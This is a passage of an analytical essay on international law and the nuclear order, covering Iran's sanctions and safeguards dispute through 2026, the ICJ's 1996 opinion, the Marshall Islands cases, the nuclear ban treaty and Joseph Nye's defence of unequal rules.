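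The IAEA board had condemned Iran's concealment rather than enrichment itself. But after the board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions when it refused. The NPT does not ban enrichment, and Iran had agreed to inspection but not to give up enrichment. The Council created the duty to suspend it for Iran alone, under the same Chapter VII powers it had used for Resolution 1540, and Russia and China voted in favour.

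In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany. In exchange for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent and its stockpile to 300 kilograms for fifteen years, and to accept fewer centrifuges and closer inspection. The other parties accepted that Iran would enrich uranium on its own soil, and promised that its programme would be treated like that of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT once the agreement had run its course. Iran's special status was therefore supposed to end on a set date, which colonial peoples under the standard of civilization were seldom promised.

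The Security Council lifted its sanctions but included a "snapback" clause. Any participant in the agreement could complain of significant non-performance, and the sanctions would return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Because a permanent member could veto that vote, Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone and Russia could not stop them. Iran had no comparable way to force the United States to keep its commitments. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was observing the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021.

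On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, this time over its failure to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback clause, and the UN sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China say the snapback was unlawful, and Russia argues that later measures based on it have no legal basis either.

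A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. On 9 September the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. (The resolution cites the non-compliance finding of June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, although the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026.) Iran's foreign ministry replied that the attacks had caused the supposed non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). That reasonably explains why inspectors cannot enter the bombed sites, but it does not answer the finding on undeclared material, which came before the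 first strike.

Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who were supposed to monitor the sanctions. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. According to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), the Council had never approved the panel's members. Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Washington then sought a new monitoring body, while governments still disagreed about whether the sanctions were legally in force.

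In November 2026 the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported. Inspectors had not found a diversion but lacked the information to exclude one. Before the 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Since February 2026 inspectors have been able to visit only the Bushehr power station. According to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, Britain, France, Germany and the United States say that a state cannot suspend safeguards on its own authority, while Iran, Russia and China say that full inspections must wait for an end to attacks and guarantees against new ones. At the end of November Iran's foreign minister said that talks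 with Washington had made no new progress.

### Four outsiders compared

The warhead figures below are the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for January 2025. Iran is a party to the NPT but is not one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes.

| | India | Israel | Pakistan | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Never joined | Never joined | Never joined | Non-nuclear-weapon state since 1970 |
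| Weapons | About 180 | About 90, never officially confirmed | About 170 | None known |
| Safeguards | Listed civil sites; no finding of non-compliance | A few sites, not the Dimona reactor; no finding | Some civil sites; no finding | All nuclear material; non-compliance found in 2005 and 2025 |
| Sanctions | US and other national measures, since lifted; no UN sanctions | No UN sanctions | US measures imposed and waived several times; no UN sanctions | UN sanctions from 2006 to 2016 and from September 2025, the latter disputed |
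| Exemptions | NSG waiver of 2008 | None from the NSG | None from the NSG, but China has supplied reactors under a contested claim that an older deal allows it | None; the 2015 agreement accepted limited enrichment |

### Promises, alliances and markets

The simplest defence of this pattern is that Iran made promises that India, Israel and Pakistan did not. Inspectors can find a breach only where a state has accepted a duty, so the lack of findings against the other three does not prove favouritism. A government that joins the NPT, receives civilian help and conceals its work has also deceived its partners in a way that India, which openly rejected the treaty, did not. This defence explains the third row of the table well.

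It explains the sanctions less well, because the law leaves governments wide discretion over how to respond to a breach. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium, some of it to nearly weapons grade, and had separated a little plutonium. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance. South Korea's experiments were far smaller than Iran's programme, and it cooperated after they became known. But South Korea was also an American ally, and the NPT does not specify how large a concealed programme must be before the board reports it.

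The promises also don't explain why the NSG waived a rule for India, although they do explain why India had broken none. Critics have a strong argument here, because a government comparing the two cases could conclude that a state does better by staying out of the treaty and building a bomb than by joining and enriching under inspection.

Alliances explain much of the remaining difference in treatment. Before the Indian test the United States was negotiating to sell reactors to the Shah's government, and in the following years it discussed much larger sales, although it still wanted a say over any reprocessing. The 1979 revolution changed Iran's foreign policy without changing its people or culture. American treatment of Pakistan changed with the wars in Afghanistan. Washington cut aid in 1979 because of Pakistan's enrichment programme, restored it after the Soviet invasion, cut it again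 in 1990 after Soviet troops had left, and lifted most of the remaining sanctions in 2001 when it needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban. A fixed ranking of civilizations cannot explain these reversals. A ranking by form of government explains little more, since the Shah was an autocrat and generals ruled Pakistan during both periods of renewed American support.

Friendship with Washington only partly explains how these programmes are treated. The National Security Archive notes that Kissinger acquiesced in Israel's nuclear programme but worked to check Pakistan's in 1975 and 1976, when Pakistan was still formally an American ally. Timing is one likely reason, since Israel probably already had weapons while Pakistan was still trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Governments often press hardest while they can still prevent a state from building a bomb, then accommodate it if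 it succeeds.

Commercial interests also influenced the rules. American officials expected France to accept export controls partly because foreign enrichment plants would compete with French ones. Exporters later wanted to sell to India, but American sales were slow to start, which suggests that Washington cared more about strategy than reactor orders.

Most of this evidence counts against a colonial or racial explanation, but not against the charge that states outside the recognized class are treated according to their political acceptability. If alliances determine how severely other states treat a nuclear programme, those states are not applying a single legal rule. Officials' language can still carry older assumptions. In the 2026 sanctions debate, the American deputy ambassador accused Russia and China of supporting "rogue regimes", a label Anghie traces back to the idea of the uncivilized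 state. But some governments outside the West also fear Iran. In June 2026 Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates joined Western governments in calling for every state to enforce the restored sanctions, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). To obtain civilian nuclear technology, the Emirates had given up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States.

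The great powers also disagree about which governments are acceptable. Russia and China protect Iran from new measures in the Council. India applied to join the NSG in 2016, and Pakistan soon followed. China, Pakistan's main nuclear supplier, opposed an exception for India and called for common criteria for every state outside the NPT. China had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the critics of the 2008 waiver had lacked a common test. NSG members would have had to decide whether the test should consider a country's export record, which would hurt Pakistan because of the Khan network, or only its present commitments. They did not agree on a test that year and admitted neither country.

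## Legal challenges to the nuclear hierarchy

A government that objects to the nuclear order cannot appeal a decision of the Nuclear Suppliers Group or overturn a vote of the Security Council. States without nuclear weapons have therefore asked the International Court of Justice to rule on what obligations nuclear-armed states have to other states, and have negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which does not recognize any state as a nuclear-weapon state.

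### The 1996 advisory opinion

The early record of the International Court of Justice was discouraging. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France announced that it would stop them, and in 1974 the judges ruled that the claims were moot. When France prepared underground tests in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The judges refused because the first case had concerned only atmospheric tests. Ranganathan, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Court*, objects that New Zealand had originally sued over harm to the ocean environment, and that scientists had since learned how dangerous underground tests could be.

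Campaigners and non-aligned governments were by then seeking advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice. Some UN bodies can request these opinions, which are not binding but carry authority, without any state's consent. In 1993 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked whether using nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. In December 1994 the General Assembly asked whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Ranganathan recounts that a delegate from Vanuatu had told the WHO's assembly that the campaign against atmospheric testing in the Pacific made progress only after Australia and New Zealand went to court.

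The judges answered both requests on 8 July 1996. They declined the WHO's request because its work on health did not depend on whether using the weapons was legal, but they accepted the General Assembly's question. Judge Shigeru Oda of Japan would have refused that too, because he thought campaigners were using the Court to pursue a political goal they had failed to achieve by negotiation. His colleagues replied that a legal opinion may be especially necessary when political considerations are prominent.

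In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say definitively whether it would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when a state's very survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, so President Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria decided the matter with his casting vote. Among the seven opponents, the judges from Guyana, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka thought the law already banned any use of the weapons, while the American and French judges thought that some uses could be lawful.

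The case the judges left undecided suited the nuclear-armed states, which justify their arsenals mainly as a last resort. But the judges referred to the survival of "a State" without following the NPT's classes of states, so Pakistan or Israel could rely on the gap as easily as Britain could. Ranganathan sees some merit in the judges' silence, drawing on the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi. He argued that to give a precise answer, the judges would have had to set out when a nuclear explosion is necessary and proportionate, which would have conceded that such weapons are sometimes lawful and made their use sound normal. That is a fair defence of the judges' restraint, but governments still treated the gap as permission.

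Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka, one of the three judges who wanted a complete ban, wrote the dissent closest to TWAIL. He held that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons was illegal in any circumstances. To show that humanitarian limits on war were not a European invention, he drew on Hindu, Buddhist, Chinese, Islamic, African and Christian traditions. He cited the *Ramayana*, an ancient Indian epic in which Rama forbids his brother to use a weapon that would destroy the whole enemy people, including those who could not fight. He also argued that the laws of war could not contain one set of rules for nuclear powers and another for everyone else. Anghie (2017), in *Politic, Cautious, and Meticulous*, quotes his answer to those who feared that powerful states would ignore such a ruling: "collisions with the colossal have not deterred the law on its upward course".

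The judges then went beyond the General Assembly's question and declared unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards complete nuclear disarmament and bring those talks to a successful end. Article VI of the NPT mentions only pursuing negotiations, so the judges had extended the duty from negotiating to achieving a result. They included a national of each of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

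Bedjaoui wrote in a separate declaration that the duty had also become customary law. If he was right, it binds India, Israel and Pakistan even though they never joined the NPT. The Court as a whole said only that the duty formally concerned the treaty's parties, who made up the vast majority of states. The General Assembly has endorsed the Court's finding in a resolution every year since, but the nuclear-armed states have not begun the negotiations these resolutions call for. Because no state can conclude a negotiation alone, each can blame the others for the lack of a result.

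### The Marshall Islands sue nine states

The Marshall Islands, a small Pacific country, passed from German to Japanese and then to American rule. After the Second World War, the United States governed it as trustee for the United Nations, with a duty to protect its people. The United States exploded 67 nuclear devices there between 1946 and 1958. The Marshall Islands joined the UN in 1991 and the NPT in 1995. On 24 April 2014, it filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine states that have nuclear weapons.

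Only three of the applications became cases, because the Court can judge a state only with its consent. Britain, India and Pakistan had already accepted its jurisdiction through general declarations. China, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States had not, and none agreed when the Marshall Islands invited them to accept it for these cases. As a result, only the three states that had already shown some willingness to face judges had to respond, and the United States, which had carried out the tests, did not.

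*Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the International Court of Justice's judgment in the British case, sets out the claim. The Marshall Islands accused Britain of breaching Article VI and customary law by failing to pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations, by improving its nuclear weapons and planning to keep them indefinitely, and by obstructing the many non-nuclear states that wanted talks. It asked for no compensation, only that the court declare the breach and order Britain to comply within a year, if necessary by starting negotiations itself. It relied on customary law alone in its cases against India and Pakistan, as Bedjaoui's 1996 declaration had suggested it could. It also chose Bedjaoui as its own temporary judge, which the rules allow when a party has no national on the bench.

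Two campaigning organizations, the International Association of Lawyers Against Nuclear Arms and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, had proposed the litigation, and the lawyers worked without pay. Venzke, in *Public Interests in the International Court of Justice*, compares this with how African governments jointly financed the case that Ethiopia and Liberia brought against South Africa in the 1960s. In both cases, a few states sued for a cause that had stalled at the UN.

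Britain raised five objections before any argument about disarmament itself. It said that it had no legal dispute with the Marshall Islands, that exceptions in the two countries' declarations excluded the claim on two grounds, that the Court could not rule without the other nuclear powers present, and that a judgment would have no practical effect. The judges ruled only on the first objection.

### A dispute that one side must know about

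The Court decides disputes, and by its settled definition, a dispute exists when one party positively opposes the claim of another. In October 2016, the judges dismissed all three cases because they found no dispute, the first time the Court had dismissed an entire case on that ground. They applied what critics call the awareness test. According to the majority, a dispute exists only if the evidence shows that, before the applicant filed its case, the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the applicant opposed its views.

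The Marshall Islands offered four kinds of evidence, beginning with two public statements. In September 2013, its foreign minister urged all nuclear-armed states at the UN to intensify their efforts towards disarmament. The majority read this as an appeal that accused nobody of breaking the law. At a conference in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, its representative went further, saying that states with nuclear arsenals were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". The majority found this too general because it named no state and described no particular conduct. They added that the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons and that Britain had not attended. India had attended, but the majority reached the same conclusion in its case.

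The Marshall Islands' lawyers also cited the lawsuit itself, votes at the UN and Britain's conduct as evidence of a dispute. The majority answered that a lawsuit cannot create the dispute it depends on, because the respondent would then have no chance to react before being sued. They noted that a General Assembly resolution often contains many propositions, so a vote against it does not show what a state thinks of each. They also rejected Britain's renewal of its arsenal as evidence because, in their view, the Marshall Islands had never complained of that conduct specifically.

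The awareness test has some merit. A respondent has a fair interest in learning of an accusation before it must defend itself, and senior British officials had visited the Marshall Islands before the case without hearing one. A letter to London would probably have been enough. But the majority also stated that the law does not require a diplomatic protest, prior negotiation or notice of a claim. A state that follows those rules may still fail the test, and it is hard to see how it could be sure of passing without giving some kind of notice.

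The timing made matters worse, because the Court delivered one of the precedents for the test, a judgment in a case between Nicaragua and Colombia, on 17 March 2016, the day after the hearings in the Marshall Islands cases ended. Vice-President Abdulqawi Yusuf of Somalia added that in this and an earlier precedent, the judges had merely observed that the respondent knew of the applicant's position, without making knowledge a requirement.

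Each judgment involved two votes, first on whether a dispute existed and then on whether the Court could go on to consider the merits.

| Respondent | For the objection that no dispute existed | For ending the case |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8–8, decided by the President's casting vote | 9–7 |
| India | 9–7 | 10–6 |
| Pakistan | 9–7 | 10–6 |

The tie occurred only in the British case, though Anghie writes as though it decided all three. Yusuf's vote accounts for the difference. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the India case, he rejected the awareness test but found no disagreement between India and the Marshall Islands, because India had consistently voted for disarmament talks at the UN. He also found no disagreement in Pakistan's case, but he did find one in Britain's. Peter Tomka of Slovakia cast the extra vote in the second column. He thought there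 was a dispute in each case, but also that the Court could not judge one nuclear power's conduct without the others before it.

Ranganathan thinks Yusuf misunderstood the question. The Marshall Islands claimed that India had a duty to negotiate and had breached it. India's sympathy for disarmament might have helped it win on the merits, but it did not mean the two governments agreed about whether India had broken the law.

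Several judges pointed out that the applicant could correct the defect by filing again, since nobody could now claim to be unaware of its complaint. Britain soon prevented this by amending its declaration in February 2017 to exclude claims about nuclear weapons or disarmament unless the other four recognized nuclear-weapon states also consented and took part.

### Nuclear empire and the Court

Anghie interprets the result most broadly. He argues that the world lives under an "empire of nuclear weapons" whose rules are presented as neutral requirements of security and self-defence, and that an empire's courts can question everything except the empire's own foundation. He takes this idea from Chief Justice John Marshall of the United States, who wrote in 1823 that conquest gives a title which "the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny". He notes that the victors of 1945 signed the agreement for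 the Nuremberg trials on 8 August, between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the founding acts of modern international criminal law and of nuclear war fell in the same week.

The chronology gives less support to another part of Anghie's argument. Governments signed the UN Charter, with its five permanent Security Council seats and the Court's Statute attached, on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first nuclear test. Nuclear weapons therefore cannot have founded the institution, although they may well have strengthened the states at its head. Anghie also concedes that his metaphor may be too deterministic, because the dissenting opinions persuade him that the case could have gone the other way.

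Andrea Bianchi, whose argument Anghie adopts, makes a narrower claim of structural bias. This is an institution's tendency to favour certain outcomes because of its composition and habits of reasoning, without any individual acting in bad faith. Bianchi thinks the judges had two respectable legal arguments and chose the one that left existing power undisturbed. He attributes this to their careers, since many had been government legal advisers or diplomats, and people with that experience tend to regard the distribution of power among states as something law should leave alone. Formal reasoning then makes the choice look technically necessary.

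His explanation is incomplete. Serving a state may shape a judge's outlook, but it did not determine which side judges took in this case, since several dissenters had similar careers. Bedjaoui had been a minister and an ambassador, Mohamed Bennouna had been Morocco's ambassador to the UN, and James Crawford of Australia had represented many governments before the Court.

Galindo's *On Form, Substance, and Equality Between States* examines the Court's procedural rules. Galindo, who taught law in Brazil and advised its foreign ministry but wrote in a personal capacity, was surprised that TWAIL scholars had paid these rules so little attention. The awareness test applies to every state alike, so it respects equality before a court, the most modest of Simpson's three kinds of equality. Galindo argues that the test still burdens weak states more. They have few diplomats and often rely on the General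 Assembly as their main or only forum, yet the majority gave speeches and votes there little weight as evidence.

His argument about speeches and votes is stronger than his argument about cost. Sending a diplomatic note takes few resources, and the Marshall Islands had experienced lawyers. The test still harmed the Marshall Islands, mainly because nobody had clearly stated the requirement before it filed. In future cases, the test will hurt states because they are badly advised more than because they are poor, though badly advised states may often be poor.

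Venzke compares the 2016 decision with the Court's most notorious judgment. Ethiopia and Liberia had accused South Africa of violating its duties in South West Africa, now Namibia, which it governed under a League of Nations mandate and where it was imposing apartheid. In 1962 the Court agreed to hear the case. In 1966, after changes on the bench, the judges split evenly, and the Australian president used his casting vote to hold that the two applicants had no legal right of their own at stake. Venzke observes that the 1966 majority was entirely white and that the 2016 majority included every judge from a nuclear-armed country.

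Venzke disagrees with dissenters who blamed excessive formalism. He argues that judges find formal reasons for choices they have already made. His example is Ronny Abraham of France, the Court's president in 2016. In a 2011 case between Georgia and Russia, Abraham had defended a flexible, practical way of deciding whether a dispute existed and wanted to let Georgia's claim go ahead. Five years later he voted the other way, saying that the Court's decisions since 2011 bound him despite his reservations. Venzke finds this unconvincing. Abraham's position in 2011 does show, however, that a French judge had been willing to hear a case against a nuclear power, so simple loyalty to such states does not explain his record either.

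After 1966, newly independent governments mostly stayed away from the Court and campaigned to change its membership, and by 1969 African states had won two seats. Venzke did not expect anything comparable after 2016, but the bench has changed somewhat since then. Britain lost its seat in November 2017, for the first time since the Court opened, and Russia lost its seat in 2023. Britain lost to Dalveer Bhandari of India, so the seat stayed with a nuclear-armed state.

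### Could the split be chance?

Six of the eight judges who sided with Britain came from nuclear-armed states: China, France, India, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other two came from Italy and Japan. No judge from a nuclear-armed state voted for the Marshall Islands. *UN Court Rejects Marshall Islands Nuclear Disarmament Cases* (Wayman, 2016) lists the judges' nationalities. Wayman worked for one of the organizations behind the litigation.

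If nationality had nothing to do with the vote, it would be unlikely for all six judges from nuclear-armed states to be on the winning side. There are 12,870 ways to divide sixteen judges into a winning eight and a losing eight. Only 45 of these put all six among the winners, because the two remaining places must go to two of the other ten judges. A random split would therefore produce this result about 0.35 per cent of the time.

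The figure slightly overstates the critics' case, because the Marshall Islands had picked Bedjaoui itself and his vote was never in much doubt. Leaving him out and dividing the other fifteen judges at random gives a chance of 36 in 6,435, or about 0.56 per cent. In the India case, where nine judges formed the majority, the chance is about 1 per cent. Multiplying the results for the three cases would be a mistake, since the same judges heard them together and nearly all voted the same way each time.

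Chance is thus a poor explanation for the pattern, but the calculation does not show what caused it. Judges do not vote at random, and the result would be the same whether the six were protecting their governments, shared a cautious view of the Court's role, or had sincerely concluded that a respondent deserves a warning. Governments may also produce the pattern through their nominations. Large military powers have good reason to prefer lawyers who read the Court's jurisdiction narrowly, and such judges could vote in line with their governments' interests without compromising their own views.

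Other votes are evidence against a standing nuclear bloc. In 1996 all the judges from the five recognized weapon states supported the duty to conclude disarmament negotiations. The Chinese and Russian judges voted for the paragraph about extreme self-defence, while the American, British and French judges voted against it. Extending the bloc to countries under American protection does not explain the votes well either. The Italian and Japanese judges would fit, but Australia and Slovakia are also American allies, and their judges thought the case could meet the first requirement.

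Two of the three respondents, India and Pakistan, were also Third World states and had been represented at Bandung. Bhandari voted in favour of Pakistan, his own country's rival, as well as India and Britain. Yusuf, the only judge who distinguished between the cases, would have dismissed those against India and Pakistan but allowed the one against Britain, the former colonial power, to proceed. The cases therefore do not fit well with the claim that the Court favours the West over its former colonies. They fit much better with the claim that its majority favoured states with nuclear weapons over a state without them. That claim is compatible with TWAIL's concern for peoples, since the islanders lost to India and Pakistan too.

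### Disarmament as a duty to the whole community

Ranganathan uses the defeat to argue for a different understanding of the disarmament duty. Most legal duties run between pairs of states, such as one state's promise to let another's ships through. But lawyers also recognize obligations *erga omnes*, which a state owes to all others at once. The Court endorsed the idea in 1970, partly to repair the damage done by its 1966 judgment. In 2012 it allowed Belgium to sue Senegal for failing to prosecute a former dictator accused of torture, without requiring Belgium to show any special injury. If disarmament belongs in this category, any state may complain of a breach, even if nobody has tested nuclear weapons on its territory.

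Crawford's dissent concluded from this that a disagreement between many states about a common interest takes shape in the meetings where they debate it, so it makes little sense to look for the private exchange of letters that would precede a quarrel over a border. He read the statement at Nayarit as part of a long argument between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and considered that enough to establish a dispute.

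Ranganathan also uses the community approach to answer Britain's objection that a judgment would achieve nothing. She accepts that the Court could not order absent states to negotiate. But it could have declared whether Britain's own conduct met the standard of good faith, and Britain could have complied by supporting talks. Britain had a chance to do so within months, when the General Assembly voted to convene a conference on banning nuclear weapons, but it voted against. India and Pakistan abstained. Every duty to protect something shared, such as the climate or fish stocks, depends partly on what others do, and she sees no reason why that should make such duties unenforceable.

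Galindo's proposals would require more change. He wants to revive the *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that any member of a community may bring on its behalf, which the Court rejected in 1966. He would make nuclear powers prove that no dispute exists, instead of requiring the applicant to prove that one does. He also suggests letting outside groups submit arguments, so that the judges could hear from people harmed by nuclear weapons. Opponents of these weapons set a loose precedent when they sent the Court petitions with more than three million signatures before its 1996 opinion. But Galindo warns against organizations that claim to speak for all humanity, because people are too unequal for one voice to represent them.

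Events since 2016 show that such lawsuits remain possible. In 2022 the Court agreed to hear The Gambia's case against Myanmar over the treatment of the Rohingya minority, even though The Gambia was not specially affected. The Gambia had sent Myanmar a diplomatic note a month before filing, which the Marshall Islands had not done with its respondents. But the Court's jurisdiction in The Gambia's case came from a clause in the Genocide Convention, and the NPT has no equivalent. A stronger duty to the international community would not by itself give the Court jurisdiction over a nuclear power that does not consent.

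Critics of hierarchy have another reason to be cautious about letting any state sue in the common interest. Powerful states could sue too, and they have more lawyers and more influence over which wrongs attract attention. The approach would let small states bring such cases to the Court, but it could also give large states a new way to pursue governments they already regard as outlaws.

### A treaty with only one class

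The conference that Britain opposed met in New York in 2017 and produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). On 7 July, 122 states voted to adopt it, the Netherlands voted against it, and Singapore abstained. It came into force in January 2021. Under Article 1, every party promises never to develop, test, make, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, to help anyone else do so, or to allow another state to station them on its territory. The treaty has no cut-off date or list of exceptions, so it creates no class of recognized weapon states.

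Article 4 of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons sets out how nuclear-armed states can join. A state that has already destroyed its weapons must let an international authority verify this. A state that still has them may join first, but must take them off operational status immediately and destroy them under a binding plan. At their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022, the parties set a ten-year limit for destroying the weapons, with a possible extension of up to five years. A country that hosts another state's weapons has 90 days to get them removed. Disarming states must also accept inspections designed to detect undeclared nuclear material, which is more than the treaty requires of some parties that never had weapons. The NPT, by contrast, requires inspections only of states without nuclear weapons. The parties have not yet settled who would verify the destruction of an arsenal,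 which would be the hardest part of the task.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had strong support in the Third World, but it was not a project of the Third World alone. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the diplomacy, a Costa Rican ambassador chaired the negotiations, and a coalition of campaigners won the Nobel Peace Prize for its part in them. Several of these governments had helped to create the existing nuclear order, Ireland through its early UN resolutions and Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria by helping to draft the NPT. South Africa had built nuclear weapons under white rule and dismantled them before the end of apartheid.

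By late 2025 the TPNW had 74 parties and another 25 signatories that had not ratified it. The parties scheduled their first Review Conference for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York, with South Africa presiding. The Marshall Islands had voted for the treaty but had not signed it. One of its concerns was Article 6, which makes each party responsible for helping victims and cleaning up contamination on its own territory, even if another country caused the harm. Article 7 asks other parties to assist and says that a party which used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to do so, but the United States, which tested weapons in the islands, is not a party. Although the treaty treats states equally, it might therefore leave the islanders with the disproportionate burden they already bear.

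No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Britain, France and the United States announced on the day of its adoption that they did not intend ever to become parties, and they deny that it creates any customary rule that would bind them. The absence of these states is the most serious objection to the treaty. Nearly all its parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, the lower class in that treaty's hierarchy, so the equal prohibition mostly repeats their earlier promise. The parties have added some new duties, such as the bans on threats and on hosting weapons, but they have not removed any warheads.

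In Simpson's theory, legalized hegemony depends on lesser powers recognizing the elite's status. This suggests that the TPNW has an effect that warhead counts don't capture, because it allows those powers to withdraw some of their recognition. They still grant some, since they remain in the NPT and the TPNW's preamble praises the NPT as a cornerstone of disarmament. Weaker states at The Hague in 1907 could prevent a privilege by refusing to accept it, but by 2017 the nuclear-weapon states had held theirs for half a century and did not need anyone to renew their consent.

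*Questioning International Nuclear Weapons Law as a Field of Resistance* raises a more basic doubt about whether nuclear law works against nuclear weapons at all. Much of the evidence supports this doubt. The 1996 opinion left room for using the weapons, the judges in 2016 never reached the question of disarmament, and Britain shielded itself from a second lawsuit by changing a declaration. Campaigners who focus on legal procedures may also give the armed states years in which they only have to argue. But Vanuatu's delegate had a point about the Pacific tests. Australia and New Zealand never got a judgment on whether those tests were lawful, yet their lawsuits added to the pressure on France, and the judges held France to its announcement that it would stop testing in the atmosphere. France continued testing underground in the Pacific until January 1996.

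## The case for unequal nuclear rules

Defenders of the governments that stay outside the TPNW argue that an unequal nuclear order is safer than the available alternatives, for weak states as well as strong ones. The governments themselves do not usually claim that the present order is equal. The best-known version of the defenders' argument is "NPT: The Logic of Inequality", a 1985 *Foreign Policy* article by the American political scientist Joseph Nye. Nye accepted that the NPT discriminates, but argued that most states tolerate some inequality in weapons because they have more to fear from equality, which would leave every state free to build the bomb in a world without a government.

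Defenders of unequal rules argue that each new arsenal adds another group of people who might misread a crisis or lose control of a warhead. A state that builds a bomb may also provoke its neighbour into building one, leaving both worse off. Because existing arsenals will not vanish soon, the practical choice is between restraint by most states and restraint by none. Nye (2022) still held this view after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, arguing that in the long term every country gains more from a strong non-proliferation regime than from its own arsenal.

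Nye had been responsible for much of American non-proliferation policy as a State Department official in the late 1970s, and in *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime* he warned readers that this was a "possible barrier to objectivity". His argument could still be correct, but it is fair to ask whether he would have accepted the bargain without knowing which class his own country would belong to.

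### Nye's conditions and the record

Nye did not defend nuclear weapons unconditionally. In his book *Nuclear Ethics* (1986) he drew on the just war tradition, a long line of thought about when and how it is right to fight, to set limits on nuclear deterrence. He restates his five maxims in Diplomatic Courier's *Is Nuclear War Inevitable?*:

- self-defence is a just but limited cause
- nobody should ever treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons
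- states must minimize harm to innocent people
- they should reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term
- they should try to rely less on nuclear weapons over time

These conditions apply to deterrence in general, but a government that breaks them can hardly justify keeping weapons that it denies to others. The 1985 argument also implies a sixth condition, that states which give up the bomb should be safer than they would be if anyone could build one.

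Russia has clearly violated the first condition. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its soil in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States that they would respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, using nuclear warnings to deter outside help, so its arsenal protected a war of conquest. Nye replied that it is too simple to think Ukraine would have stayed safe by keeping the warheads. He is probably right, since Ukraine never had independent control of them. But Russia attacked a state that had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for Russian assurances, which also counts against the sixth condition.

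The second condition has the best record. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although China is the only one of the five recognized weapon states that promises never to use one first. The third condition is hard to check while targeting plans remain secret, but nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands and elsewhere have harmed innocent people. To reduce near-term risk, Washington and Moscow spent decades setting up hotlines, inspections and weapons limits, then let many of them lapse. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Nuclear Complacency Report 2025* (2025), and the treaty expired three years later.

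The evidence on whether states are relying less on nuclear weapons is mixed. Nye, in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, says that the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 50,000 at its Cold War peak to about 13,000, but that countries continue to modernize their arsenals. (Other estimates put the peak near 70,000.) *One Year In*, a review of President Trump's nuclear record since he returned to office, finds signs of increased American reliance on the weapons. According to The Loop's *The Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty in a fracturing global landscape*, the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, has suggested that Poland consider acquiring its own. If a NATO member doubts that forgoing nuclear weapons keeps it safe, a state without allies has more reason to doubt it.

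*The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a reply to Nye, argues that states cannot meet his conditions in today's world and need a security system that does not depend on deterrence. The record does not support so strong a claim, because states met some of the conditions for long periods. A more basic weakness in Nye's argument is that only the nuclear-armed governments decide whether they have met the conditions, and he attaches no penalty for failing.

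Failure would not give other states a good reason to arm either, since new arsenals would still be dangerous. Bass reaches a similar position in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*. He finds serious flaws in most of the usual justifications for acquiring the bomb, such as self-defence, nationalism and consistency, but he is equally critical of the arguments for keeping many of the established arsenals.

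### Bull on great-power responsibility

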